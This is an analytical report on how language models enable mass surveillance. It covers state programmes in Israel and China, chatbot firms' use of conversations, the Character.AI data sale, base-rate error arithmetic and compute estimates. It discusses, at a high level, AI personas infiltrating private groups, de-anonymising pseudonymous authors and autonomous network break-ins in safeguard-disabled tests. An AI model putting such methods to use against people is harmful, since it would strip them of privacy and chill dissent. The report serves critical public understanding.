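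In March 2025 the prison authority in Fujian province said it was using DeepSeek to build a "knowledge graph" of prisoners, a map of facts and the links between them. The graph is meant to help predict how prisoners will behave and determine how guards should manage them, using sources that include their communications, family backgrounds and risk assessments. A prison in Guangzhou reportedly used cameras at roll call to flag inmates who looked angry, and sent a psychologist to see them. These reports come from the authorities and include no measure of accuracy.

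### How the cases compare

Palestinian phone companies depend on Israel for radio frequencies and links to the outside world, which helps the Israeli army intercept calls without the companies' consent. The archive reportedly holds mobile phone calls, but it may not include calls made over end-to-end encrypted apps. China relies on companies to collect much of what it analyses. WeChat does not use end-to-end encryption, so Tencent can read what its users write, and real-name registration ties accounts to identity cards. This probably gives the Chinese state broader access to written messages than Israel has, though companies that mainly want to avoid punishment do much of the first reading.

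Neither population has much legal protection. Palestinians in the West Bank live under Israeli military rule but cannot vote for Israel's government, and the evidence behind an administrative detention is secret. Israel does have a free press and independent courts, which is partly why reporters could find officers willing to talk and publish what they said. Human Rights Watch found that many of the practices in Xinjiang appeared to break Chinese law. But the police answer only to the Communist Party, which also controls the courts, so a person on the platform's list had nobody independent to complain to.

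In both countries, the repression predates the language models. More than a decade ago, veterans of Israel's Unit 8200 said they had collected details of Palestinians' debts, illnesses and sexual orientation for use in blackmail. In 2022, before ChatGPT, Chinese police traced people who had protested against Covid lockdowns, including some who had covered their faces, and warned them at home. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI has increased the existing threats in China's justice system but has not created a new type of threat.

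In the West Bank, machine translation reportedly let officers search many more people's conversations for a reason to arrest them, because they no longer had to wait for Arabic speakers. In Xinjiang, the authorities carried out mass detention using an enormous number of officials and simple rules about things like electricity use. A language model that could read Uyghur well would let them also judge what people say to one another, with fewer officials. Minzu University's laboratory is trying to build such a model, but nobody outside the Chinese state has shown that it works.

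## How large technology firms analyse their users

Tencent scans what WeChat users write partly because Chinese law makes it responsible for that content. American technology companies analyse their users mainly for commercial reasons, and they often hold more intimate material than a government does. Search engines store the questions people ask in private. An email provider may hold twenty years of a person's letters, receipts and documents, and a map app may store a record of which clinic the person visited and when.

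Chatbots give technology firms long conversations in which people explain themselves. On Character.AI, users talk with invented characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Some of the characters play therapists or doctors. To learn as much about someone, the Stasi would have needed an informer among their closest friends. A chatbot company usually also has an email address or payment details for the account, so it seldom has to work out who is talking.

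### Advertising, training and safety checks

People tell chatbots what they want, which helps advertisers target them. Meta gets 98% of its revenue from advertising, and in December 2025 it began using conversations with its AI assistant to personalise adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Fortune (2025) reported that users cannot opt out, though Meta exempted Britain, the European Union and South Korea at first. Gizmodo notes that the change covers the messages and media people share with the assistant, which Meta has also built into WhatsApp and its Ray-Ban smart glasses. WhatsApp messages between people remain end-to-end encrypted, so Meta can read only what people send to the assistant there.

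Meta says it does not choose adverts using conversations about topics such as health, politics or trade union membership. To exclude conversations about illness, however, its software first has to identify them, so Meta still infers that a user has discussed illness. Arielle Garcia of the advertising watchdog Check My Ads told The Record that related signals could also get through. The system might ignore a diabetes diagnosis but register an interest in World Diabetes Day.

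A Meta privacy manager defended the change as a "natural progression" and said people already assumed their chats fed into personalisation, according to a second Fortune (2025) article. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, disagrees, pointing out in a letter to the US Federal Trade Commission that Meta launched its AI features in September 2023 but did not disclose this use of chats until October 2025. Meta addressed part of that complaint by excluding conversations from before the change took effect.

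OpenAI matches adverts in ChatGPT to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the adverts they have responded to. It shows adverts only on its free and cheapest paid plans, and says advertisers have no access to chats. People who turn personalisation off still see adverts based on the current conversation. Google ended a similar practice in 2017, when it stopped using the contents of Gmail messages to personalise adverts, and remained very profitable.

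Training gives companies another reason to keep what people write, because real conversations show where a model fails. OpenAI lets users of personal accounts opt out of having their chats used to improve its models, and does not train on "temporary" chats. Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would train on conversations with the consumer version of its Copilot assistant unless users opted out, but it excluded business customers. Large customers can negotiate such exclusions, while individuals have to find the right setting. In 2025, Google warned users of its Gemini chatbot that human reviewers read some conversations, and told them not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see.

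Firms analyse users most closely during safety checks. An advertising system can work with a label such as "planning a holiday", but a system looking for violent plans has to infer what someone intends. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes software that analyses what users write and how they behave. When the software flags an account or conversation, trained staff review it along with the surrounding messages and earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI also looks for patterns across conversations, because a message that seems harmless alone may be worrying when read with earlier ones.

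The companies argue that this protects people and that no employee ever sees most conversations. Both arguments have some merit. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation between January and June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. That figure does not measure how many reports were correct or led to a child's rescue, but some of the material is plainly criminal, and only the company could have noticed it.

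The second point is weaker because software can harm someone without any employee reading the conversation, if its output affects how the company or anyone else treats that person. Character.AI attached risk scores to users it had flagged and later put those scores up for sale along with other data.

### What assistants can see on a device

An assistant that acts for someone needs access to much of what that person sees. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "dots", agents that run all the time, each on its own computer, and work across the apps the user connects. To move a dinner from Thursday to Friday, such an agent might read the user's calendar and an email thread in which the guests explain why they can't come on Thursday, even though the guests have not agreed to share anything with OpenAI.

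Microsoft's Recall feature for Windows, announced in 2024, takes a picture of the screen every few seconds so that users can search for anything they have seen. Security researchers found that the first version stored this data in a form that malicious software could easily read. Microsoft delayed the launch, encrypted the data and made the feature optional. Recall processes the pictures on the user's computer, so Microsoft does not receive them.

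Recall could still take screenshots of an encrypted conversation after the messaging app had decrypted it for display. A user who installs an assistant with access to the screen can therefore expose the messages of everyone who writes to them. In 2025 Signal began blocking Recall's screenshots by default in its Windows app.

### Government demands and referrals to police

Governments can get chatbot conversations by demanding them from the companies that hold them. OpenAI's 2026 policy requires American authorities to have a warrant or equivalent to get what a user wrote, and a subpoena or other legal order to get account details such as a name or payment record. The company tells the user first unless the law forbids it or circumstances are exceptional. It may disclose data without a legal order in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.

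| Company and period | Requests for account details | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

The number of government requests OpenAI receives in a half-year grew about elevenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, but it is still tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts and granted one of the ten emergency requests. It reported national security demands separately, as the law requires, and said they affected between 0 and 249 accounts. Anthropic provided data in response to both requests it received for content and seven of the 20 for account details. At the end of 2025, then, governments were using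 these legal demands to investigate particular people, not to read everyone's chats.

OpenAI also requires a government request to identify the accounts it concerns. That would rule out a demand for the accounts of everyone who had asked about a particular protest, which would be the chatbot equivalent of the geofence warrant in *Chatrie*. But this is a company policy, and a court could order broader disclosure. In November 2025 a New York judge ordered OpenAI to give lawyers for *The New York Times* and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, for a copyright case. Staab, Lermen and their colleagues showed that text often still contains enough clues to identify its writer after such details are removed.

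Companies also report users to the police on their own initiative. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It had received only 146 government requests for content in the previous six months. OpenAI did not disclose figures for earlier quarters or how many referrals led to charges. It has promised a safety report early in 2027, but has not committed to publishing error rates.

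OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the police arrested him. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. If the allegation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his side of the conversation. ChatGPT's replies could matter a good deal, for example if they showed that he and the chatbot were writing a story.

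OpenAI seems to have broadened its test for referring users to the police. In 2025 it wrote that it might contact the police about "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", a statement that angered many users, as Al-Sibai reported for the technology site Futurism. By April 2026 the standard was an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and the user did not have to mention a target, a method or a time. The broader test may catch people who plan carefully, but it will probably also catch more people who are only venting.

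The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so OpenAI needs no warrant to scan its users' conversations. No judge reviews a referral before the police receive it, and the main check on these referrals is the company's own judgement about what is dangerous. A government could pressure the company to report protest organisers as well as would-be murderers, though there is no public evidence that this has happened.

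### The sale of Character.AI

A company's promises about data may not hold if the company fails. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and offered its business for sale, including its users' chats. On 23 November, 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected in court. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had talked about suicide, eating disorders or sex, and the company had linked each chat to a profile and an IP address, which can reveal roughly where someone is.

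Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The attorneys general complained that the buyer would not have to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data, and could pass the chats to others without telling users, the states or the court. The lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was one day old when Character.AI chose it. The contract named no parent company or investors.

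The signed contract for Character.AI's sale supports much of the complaint. Its terms include a court order letting users' chats move to the buyer without fresh consent (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Character.AI's privacy assurances expire when the sale closes, and the buyer makes no commitments about privacy or safety after that.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, $24.7 million of it in cash. That is about $1.70 for each adult American account, and the price also includes the app, the brand and the AI models. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said it was transferring the chats so that people could keep using their accounts, and that the buyer would receive no data from under-18s'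 accounts.

Leaving out the children's data meets one of the states' main demands. The company's explanation is reasonable, since a chat service that lost everyone's chats would be worth little to its users, but it does not rule out the new owner later using the chats for something else or selling them on. The court is due to hear the case on 7 and 8 December, and the judge could still add conditions.

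Nothing suggests that a government is behind the bid. Under terms like these, though, an intelligence agency could buy such an archive through a front company or from a later owner, and the users might never find out.

### What a company could do for itself

A few companies have already used their access to users' data against critics. In 2012 Microsoft searched a blogger's Hotmail account to find out which employee had leaked Windows code. It did not need a court order because the messages were on its own servers. After the search became public in 2014, Microsoft promised to leave such cases to the police. In 2022 employees of ByteDance, which then owned TikTok, examined data from journalists' accounts to find their sources inside the company. ByteDance admitted to the search, which did not identify the sources.

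In both cases, the company started with a particular person. A company could instead use a language model to search every mailbox for people who seemed likely to talk to a journalist. No AI company is known to have done this. Employers can search their own staff's messages more easily because they usually control workplace accounts. Microsoft, for example, lets a customer's administrators search employees' Copilot conversations during an investigation.

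Facebook has shown that a platform can also influence its users, though only slightly in the experiments it has published. For a week in 2012, it ran an experiment on nearly 700,000 people without telling them, showing some of them fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones. The first group's own posts became very slightly gloomier, and the second group's very slightly more cheerful. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million people a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who said they had voted. Facebook's researchers and their academic colleagues estimated that this produced about 340,000 extra votes.

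Facebook did not choose the recipients of its voting reminder by party. A company that wanted to change a result could send the reminder only to people whose messages suggested that they would vote for its preferred side, and language models can make that guess reasonably well for active, partisan users. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because each person would see only an ordinary reminder. Such a campaign could decide a close election but would achieve little in a lopsided one. Employees might expose it, as they have exposed much else about these companies.

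A company cannot imprison its users, and they can leave its service. But what they have already written may remain after they leave, and leaving may be hard for someone who relies on the service for work and to keep in touch with family and friends.

### Keeping users' words from the company

The simplest technical way to protect users' privacy is to run the model on their own devices, but phones lack the memory for the largest models. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters takes up about 1.5 gigabytes and fits on a phone, while one with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes. Small models can summarise a message or suggest a reply, but people who want the best answers still have to send their questions to a data centre.

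Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, is meant to make it safer for users to send personal data to Apple's servers for AI processing. Apple publishes the software that these servers run. Before the phone sends a request, the server has to prove, using a key built into its hardware, that it is running one of the published versions. The phone then encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it. The server deletes the data after answering, and Apple's engineers cannot log in to view it. Meta and Google announced similar systems in 2025, Meta's for AI features in WhatsApp.

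Users still have to trust the hardware, and researchers with physical access to other companies' supposedly sealed chips have extracted secrets from them. Publishing the software helps only if outsiders examine it. The seal also covers only the processing, so if the published software included a classifier that reported certain conversations, the server would report them as designed. Critics make the same objection to scanning on phones.

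Sealed processing also removes most of the commercial reasons for holding the data. A company that cannot read conversations cannot train AI models on them or have staff review threats, and it would have to build any advertising features or child-protection checks into the sealed system. Apple earns most of its money from devices and services other than advertising, so it gives up less by sealing everything than Meta would.

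Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, lets staff study how people use the chatbot Claude without reading individual conversations. One model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The system then uses embeddings to group similar summaries and discards groups with too few users. Another model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a final check removes any group that could identify someone. An analyst might learn that many people ask for help with immigration forms, but not who they are.

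Clio reduces casual snooping by employees, but Anthropic still has the original conversations. The privacy steps also depend on models following instructions, so they lack the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy. Anthropic can also trace a group back to its members, as it did when it used Clio to find and remove a network of accounts that were producing spam. Even a group with no names attached can be sensitive. If it showed 400 people asking how to organise a walkout at one warehouse, the warehouse's owner could start preparing for a strike without knowing who they were.

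## Errors, base rates and what they do and do not prevent

Any system that judges a whole population will misjudge some people. Ball observes that most criticism of mass surveillance has assumed that it does not work. The usual argument is that a search for a few terrorists among millions of people produces more false alarms than investigators can check. The arithmetic is correct, but false alarms are an obstacle on this scale only when the search is for something rare.

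### The base-rate argument

Jonas and Harper (2006) made the classic case against searching everyone's records for patterns that might reveal a future terrorist in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Companies can learn what credit card fraud looks like from many thousands of examples a year, but terrorist attacks are too few and too different from one another to supply a pattern. Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare.

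The calculation needs one more term, the false positive rate, which is the share of people without the trait whom the test wrongly flags:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose 5,000 people in a country of 50 million are plotting violence, a base rate of 0.01%. A test flags 99% of the plotters and 1% of everyone else. It flags 4,950 plotters and about 500,000 innocent people, so only about 1% of the people it flags are plotters.

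Now suppose the same test is used to detect a political opinion that 20% of people hold. It flags 9.9 million people who hold the opinion and 400,000 who don't, for a precision of about 96%. Precision rises because the target group is far larger, even though the test is no more accurate than before.

| Who the government is looking for | Number in the country | Precision if the test flags 99% of them and 1% of others | Precision if it flags 80% of them and 20% of others |
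|---|---|---|---|
| People plotting violence | 5,000 | 1% | 0.04% |
| Protest organisers | 50,000 | 9% | 0.4% |
| People who have joined a protest | 1 million | 67% | 8% |
| People who hold a common opinion | 10 million | 96% | 50% |

In *The Politics of Paranoia and Intimidation*, Rudmin (2006) calculated that if a system caught 40% of 1,000 American terrorists and wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, only 1.3% of the people it flagged would be terrorists. If a system instead looked for the 30% of voters who then wanted President Bush impeached, 98% of the people it flagged would be correctly identified, even if it wrongly flagged one person in 100. In *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, Schneier (2006) agreed that such surveillance was useless against terrorists but useful for monitoring political opponents.

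Rudmin then suggested that the NSA, which must have known the mathematics, was either paranoid or spying on the opposition. That does not follow, because the NSA could have been using the data in other ways. In the phone-records programme, for instance, analysts started from phone numbers they already suspected instead of testing the whole population.

### What the example assumes

The 96% figure assumes a far more accurate test for opinions than any in the published experiments described earlier. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 0.80 when it sorted Republicans from Democrats on Reddit. A system that classified 80% of each party correctly would have about that score, and the last column of the table uses those error rates. At those rates, half the people the system listed as holding the opinion would not hold it. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, but a whole population is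 harder to sort than a sample of active partisans.

An operator can improve precision by accepting that the system will miss most of the people who hold the opinion. If a stricter threshold caught 30% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, the list would contain 3 million correct names and 400,000 wrong ones, a precision of 88%. That may be enough for a government that wants to keep its critics out of public jobs.

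The example also tests each person only once. Schneier counts events instead in *We're Giving Up Privacy and Getting Little in Return*. He supposes that Americans generate a trillion events a year, such as emails, calls and purchases, and that ten of them point to real plots. Even an unrealistically accurate system would then raise a billion false alarms for every plot. A system that judges each message separately will therefore do much worse than one that weighs everything a person has written.

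### What bulk collection has contributed to counter-terrorism

Stellarwind, the secret NSA surveillance programme that began after the attacks of 11 September 2001, gave the FBI few useful tips about possible terrorists. In a sample that the FBI reviewed, 1.2% of the tips had contributed significantly to identifying a terrorist, deporting a suspect or developing an informant, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report shows doubts about value of NSA*. A second review, of all the leads from the programme's wiretaps between August 2004 and January 2006, found that none had been useful. Robert Mueller, then the FBI's director, still valued the programme because he thought the bureau had to follow every lead. Checking many useless tips may be worthwhile if one in 80 stops a massacre.

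The official reviews of the Section 215 phone-records programme support the base-rate argument less directly than critics often suggest, because the reviewers mainly complained that the records added little, not that they buried analysts in false alarms. In *Statement of David Medine* (2014), Medine told Congress on behalf of PCLOB, which he chaired, that besides giving extra leads on known suspects, the records had helped mainly by showing that some foreign plots had no American connection. *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), by the President's Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies, found that the programme had not been essential to preventing attacks.

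Michael Morell, a former CIA official and member of the review group, wrote soon afterwards that the programme "would likely have prevented 9/11" if it had existed in time. The Center for Security Policy's *A Critique of the Recommendations* cites him against the group's own report. But Jonas and Harper's account of the attacks suggests that the agencies mostly failed to use the information they had. In March 2000 the CIA learned that Nawaf al-Hazmi, whom it had linked to al-Qaeda, had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not tell the FBI. His name and address were in the San Diego phone book. When the FBI began looking for his companion Khalid al-Mihdhar in August 2001, it gave the job to one agent, who had never handled a counter-terrorism lead.

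Jonas and Harper also describe how the data broker Hank Asher tried to find the hijackers by profile. Shortly after the attacks, he searched American records for people with characteristics he thought might suggest terrorism, including religion and ethnicity. His list of 1,200 people included five of the 19 hijackers, a precision of 0.4% and a recall of 26%, even though he already knew what kind of attack he was looking for.

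The British evidence is more favourable. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Bulk Powers Review* (2016) examined many case studies and found that bulk powers played an important part in averting threats. British agencies also used their phone records far more. MI5 made 20,042 applications to see such data in 2015, whereas the NSA had started its queries from about 300 numbers in a year. Liberty (2016), a civil liberties group, complained that the review was rushed, that its team included former agency directors and that it apparently no longer had to test whether the powers were strictly necessary. Case studies of successes also can't show how many false leads the agencies followed.

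Jonas and Harper recommend starting with a known suspect and following the links from there. This should produce fewer false alarms, but the collection can still be large. The narrower American programme that replaced bulk collection of phone records took in data on more than 19 million numbers in 2018, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

### Errors particular to language models

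Language models weaken the objection that terrorism offers too few examples to learn from. A model trained on ordinary text can recognise two people discussing a bomb without data on thousands of earlier bombers, though it introduces errors of its own.

One type of error is invention. The software that Harrington and colleagues tested supplied words for speech that the researchers could not make out. American intelligence standards require finished reports to give sources that a reader can check. Just Security doubts that language models can meet this requirement, because a model's statements come from patterns across all its training data. This is less of a problem when a model summarises one call and cites the passage. Even then, if the agency has deleted the audio, the citation may lead only to a faulty transcript.

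Overconfident scores make it harder to tell correct flags from false ones. With most of the model set-ups that Wen and Li tested, an agency could not safely start with the names its system scored highest.

A model may also change its answer when someone repeats the question. Suppose a system wrongly flags a random 1% of innocent people each time it runs. If the agency runs it every month and keeps every flag, after a year it will have flagged about 11% of innocent people (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11), or 5.7 million. The agency could avoid most of these errors by asking several times and keeping only the answers that agree, but errors that the model makes every time are harder to remove.

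Some errors come from bias across dialects. Speech recognition, for example, is much less accurate in Lebanese Arabic than in standard Arabic. Bad transcripts could hide real threats as well as create false ones. If they raised the false positive rate from 1% to 3% for a minority that made up 10% of the population, and the rate stayed at 1% for everyone else, a quarter of the innocent people flagged would belong to that minority.

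Predictions about people are especially hard to check. Just Security points out that if a model flags someone as a threat and no attack follows, the model may have been wrong, or something such as a visit from the police may have stopped the attack. If someone the model did not flag commits an attack, the model may have missed a warning sign, or there may have been none to find. The precision and recall of a system that predicts violence are therefore much harder to measure than those of a system that identifies who attended last week's meeting. No agency could confirm the worked example's 99% figure for a real system that predicts violence.

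### Automation bias

Agencies often respond to worries about errors by promising that a person will check the results. That promise is less reassuring because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence justifies. Just Security notes that analysts may also have more reason to fear blame for ignoring a correct flag than for acting on a false one. In Gaza, soldiers reportedly approved Lavender's results with almost no scrutiny.

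The system's precision probably affects how carefully officers check its flags. If 99 flags in 100 are false, officers are likely to start ignoring them and may miss real plotters. But officers also have little reason to look closely at any flag when 96 in 100 are correct, so the 400,000 people whom the opinion test wrongly flagged would have little chance of a reviewer noticing the mistake.

### Better models and second checks

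The main technical reply to Jonas and Harper came a month after their paper, in Taipale's (2007) testimony to a Senate committee, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*. Taipale said critics wrongly imagined a single test whose every positive result led to serious consequences. He argued that real detection systems work in stages, each examining only the people flagged by the previous one. He added that they can also look for the steps that come before an attack, such as identity theft or buying weapons, which are common enough to supply patterns.

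In the worked example, a second test with the same error rates would leave about 4,900 plotters and 5,000 innocent people flagged, raising precision from 1% to almost 50%. A third would raise it to 99%. The earlier estimate of the cost of rereading suggests that language models make such checks cheap.

This calculation works only if the tests' errors are unrelated. Both models may wrongly flag a crime novelist who discusses poisons with a friend, for the same reason. If the second test also flagged half of the first test's false alarms instead of 1%, precision would rise only to about 2%. A check based on different evidence, such as location records or an interview, would help more, but it would require the agency to look more closely into the lives of half a million innocent people. Taipale acknowledged that each stage further intrudes on privacy. He cited research on model systems that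 had greatly reduced false alarms while missing almost nobody, but said real systems needed more study.

A better model might not need so many checks. To reach 50% precision while catching 99% of plotters, a system could wrongly flag at most about one innocent person in 10,000. For 90% precision, the limit would be about one in 90,000. Models may become that accurate for people who discuss their plans openly. But careful plotters hide their intentions, and some attackers, like those who surprised Unit 8200 in 2015, may have no plan for a model to detect.

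Taipale argued that evasion can itself give people away, as when British forces watched side roads for drivers connected with the IRA who were trying to avoid nearby roadblocks. But plenty of innocent people also avoid roadblocks or encrypt their messages. Better models will probably improve searches for opinions more than searches for violence, because people reveal their opinions all the time.

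### Governments that accept wrongful arrests

False alarms restrain a government only if it faces consequences for them. Arresting 100 innocent people for every plotter would be a scandal in a country with independent courts and newspapers free to report it. Without these, the harm falls mostly on the people arrested. A commander who wants to meet a monthly arrest target, as one in the West Bank reportedly did, can do so with a list full of mistakes.

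A state that cares little about accuracy could also manage the follow-up work. The test for plotters flags about 505,000 people. Spending ten hours on each would occupy about 2,800 officers for a year. The Stasi had 91,000 staff in a country a third the size. A proper investigation would take far longer, but a government unconcerned with accuracy may not want one.

Low precision doesn't prevent intimidation either. Someone deciding whether to join the opposition cares how much joining would raise their risk of arrest, which depends on the ratio of recall to the false positive rate. In the worked example, the test is 99 times as likely to flag a plotter as anyone else, although 99% of the people it flags are innocent. Even the weaker test in the table is four times as likely to flag an opponent as a loyal citizen. Unless the flags are close to random, people can lower their risk by staying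 quiet.

Errors still harm a repressive government. Its officers can't watch real opponents while they are questioning harmless people, and arresting loyal citizens may turn some of them against the government.

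## What level of AI mass surveillance requires

The level of AI a government needs for mass surveillance depends on what it wants to do. Buying location records takes no AI, while finding out who secretly dislikes the president may be beyond any system now available. A government that tolerates errors may not need better AI than it can already get.

### Three positions

*How the FBI can conduct mass surveillance* (Robins-Early, *The Guardian*, 2026) reports that American authorities can already watch people at scale without AI because they can buy data about them.

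Ball makes a stronger claim. After months of talking to police officers, former intelligence agents and people inside AI companies, he concluded that existing language models could combine many sources, analyse them in real time and advise police on whom to arrest and where to find them. In his view, only policy and budgets prevent this, and an administration could at least argue in court that current law allows it.

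Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a worse form of surveillance in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. It depends on stronger systems, which he calls "powerful AI". These would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and able to run as millions of copies. In his worst case, they could break into any computer system and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. They could then list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never shown it in anything they said or did.

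These positions are about different kinds of surveillance, so they conflict less than they seem to. Amodei also worries about more modest uses, and warned in a February statement quoted by The Spokesman-Review that AI could assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. Today's agents can already do much of that.

### The tasks compared

A secret police force with enough time could do most of the tasks below to one person without AI, as the Stasi did. The table therefore rates what each task requires when a government does it to a large part of the population.

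| Task | What it takes on a large scale | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and joining records | No AI | Agencies did it with Palantir's tools before language models, according to Just Security |
| Transcribing and classifying messages | AI available in 2026 | Published tests and prices; Unit 8200's reported use |
| Identifying pseudonymous authors | AI available in 2026, if the authors leave enough clues | Experiments by Lermen and colleagues and by Wen and Li |
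| Answering questions about one person | AI available in 2026 | Agents that search the web and write up what they find |
| Infiltrating private groups with false personas | Probably AI available in 2026 | A hypothetical from Ball; a chatbot tested on simulated users |
| Breaking into devices | Probably stronger AI | Success against a simulated company network without defenders |
| Inferring disloyalty that nobody has expressed | Stronger AI, and perhaps impossible for many people | A forecast by Amodei; tests on open partisans |

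Ordinary databases have long been able to match records in bulk if they share a phone number or name. For such records, it is too strong to say that building profiles of millions of Americans "used to be computationally impractical", as David Bader, a professor at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, did in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026). But analysts using the older tools first had to sort information into categories such as name and telephone number, as Just Security explains. Language models can also use case notes, complaints and posts that nobody has sorted.

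The evidence is best for monitoring messages. Current software can transcribe, translate and classify a country's communications for a few dollars per person per year or less, though it makes many more mistakes with dialects and on bad phone lines.

**Pseudonymous authors.** Lermen and colleagues point out that their system uses clues a skilled investigator would also recognise, so the main change is the cost. Some people can be identified without a language model. In Ball's scenario, someone who once used an X account to log in to a delivery service has linked the account to a name and perhaps a home address, and an agency can buy that information.

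**Questions about one person.** An officer who wants to know whom a woman meets, what she thinks of the governor and when she is away from home can have an AI agent search her posts, messages and records and write a report. At the $1–4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid, one report on each of 342 million Americans would cost about $340 million to $1.4 billion. Reports that drew on years of private messages would cost more. An officer can check a report on one person against its source documents, which is impractical for a list of millions.

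**False personas.** The US Army had to use human agents to infiltrate protest groups during the Vietnam War, which limited how many groups it could infiltrate. In Ball's scenario, the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that post for months to build a history before joining protesters' Signal and Telegram groups. If 300 personas each handled 20,000 words a day at $50 per million words, they would cost $300 a day.

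It is less certain that people would trust AI personas. In Staab and colleagues' study, the chatbot drew out personal details only from simulated users. A persona can't attend a meeting in person, so a group could keep personas out by admitting only people whom a member has met. A large protest movement that wants newcomers would struggle to follow that rule.

**Break-ins.** The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. Break-ins by AI are therefore no longer a remote possibility.

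The test does not show that AI models could do the hacking that mass surveillance requires. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A surveillance agency would have to get into millions of phones, rather than one company's network, and stay unnoticed afterward.

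Results outside simulated networks are more mixed. In tests with real software and hardware, the security company Irregular found that the model solved more challenges than its predecessor but none at the hardest level (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses.

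**Unexpressed disloyalty.** The Republicans and Democrats GPT-4o told apart had all openly taken a side somewhere, but Amodei is referring to people who have told nobody they are disloyal. A government could ask a model to list such people today, but it would have no good way to check the names.

Ball is therefore largely right that the components of his scenario exist, but he makes them sound more reliable than the tests suggest. If 1,000 people discussed a protest under pseudonyms, police would get about 300 correct names and 33 wrong ones, assuming the 30% recall and 90% precision that Lermen and colleagues' results suggest for a country of 50 million. They would get far fewer if the protesters were careful, but police could still do a lot of damage to a protest with 100 names.

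### Computing power

Reading everything that people write and say would take only a small share of the world's AI hardware. If 342 million Americans each produced 5,000 words a day, the total would be:

342 million × 5,000 words × 1.33 tokens per word ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 26 million tokens a second

Google says its services process 1.2 billion tokens a second, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a May 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Having a model read every American's words once would take about 2% of that throughput.

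A larger model could do the reading too. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second when running a large open-weight model. If the model wrote one token for every eight it read, the American job would need about 3.3 million output tokens a second, less than 1% of the low estimate.

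Paying close attention to each person takes much more. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) projects that the AI chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run enough top-tier agents to match the working hours of 140–700 million full-time employees. Since an agent can run all 168 hours of the week and an employee works about 40, that is about 33–167 million agents running at once. Spending one agent-hour a day on each American would occupy about 14 million agents, or 9–43% of the world's supply. With cheaper models, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, and monitoring everyone this way would occupy less than 1% of them.

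Amodei considers China the most likely place for an AI-enabled dictatorship, but it has much less AI hardware than the United States. About 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If China had 10% of the projected top-tier agents and used them all for surveillance, each of its 1.4 billion people would get 3–17 minutes of attention a day.

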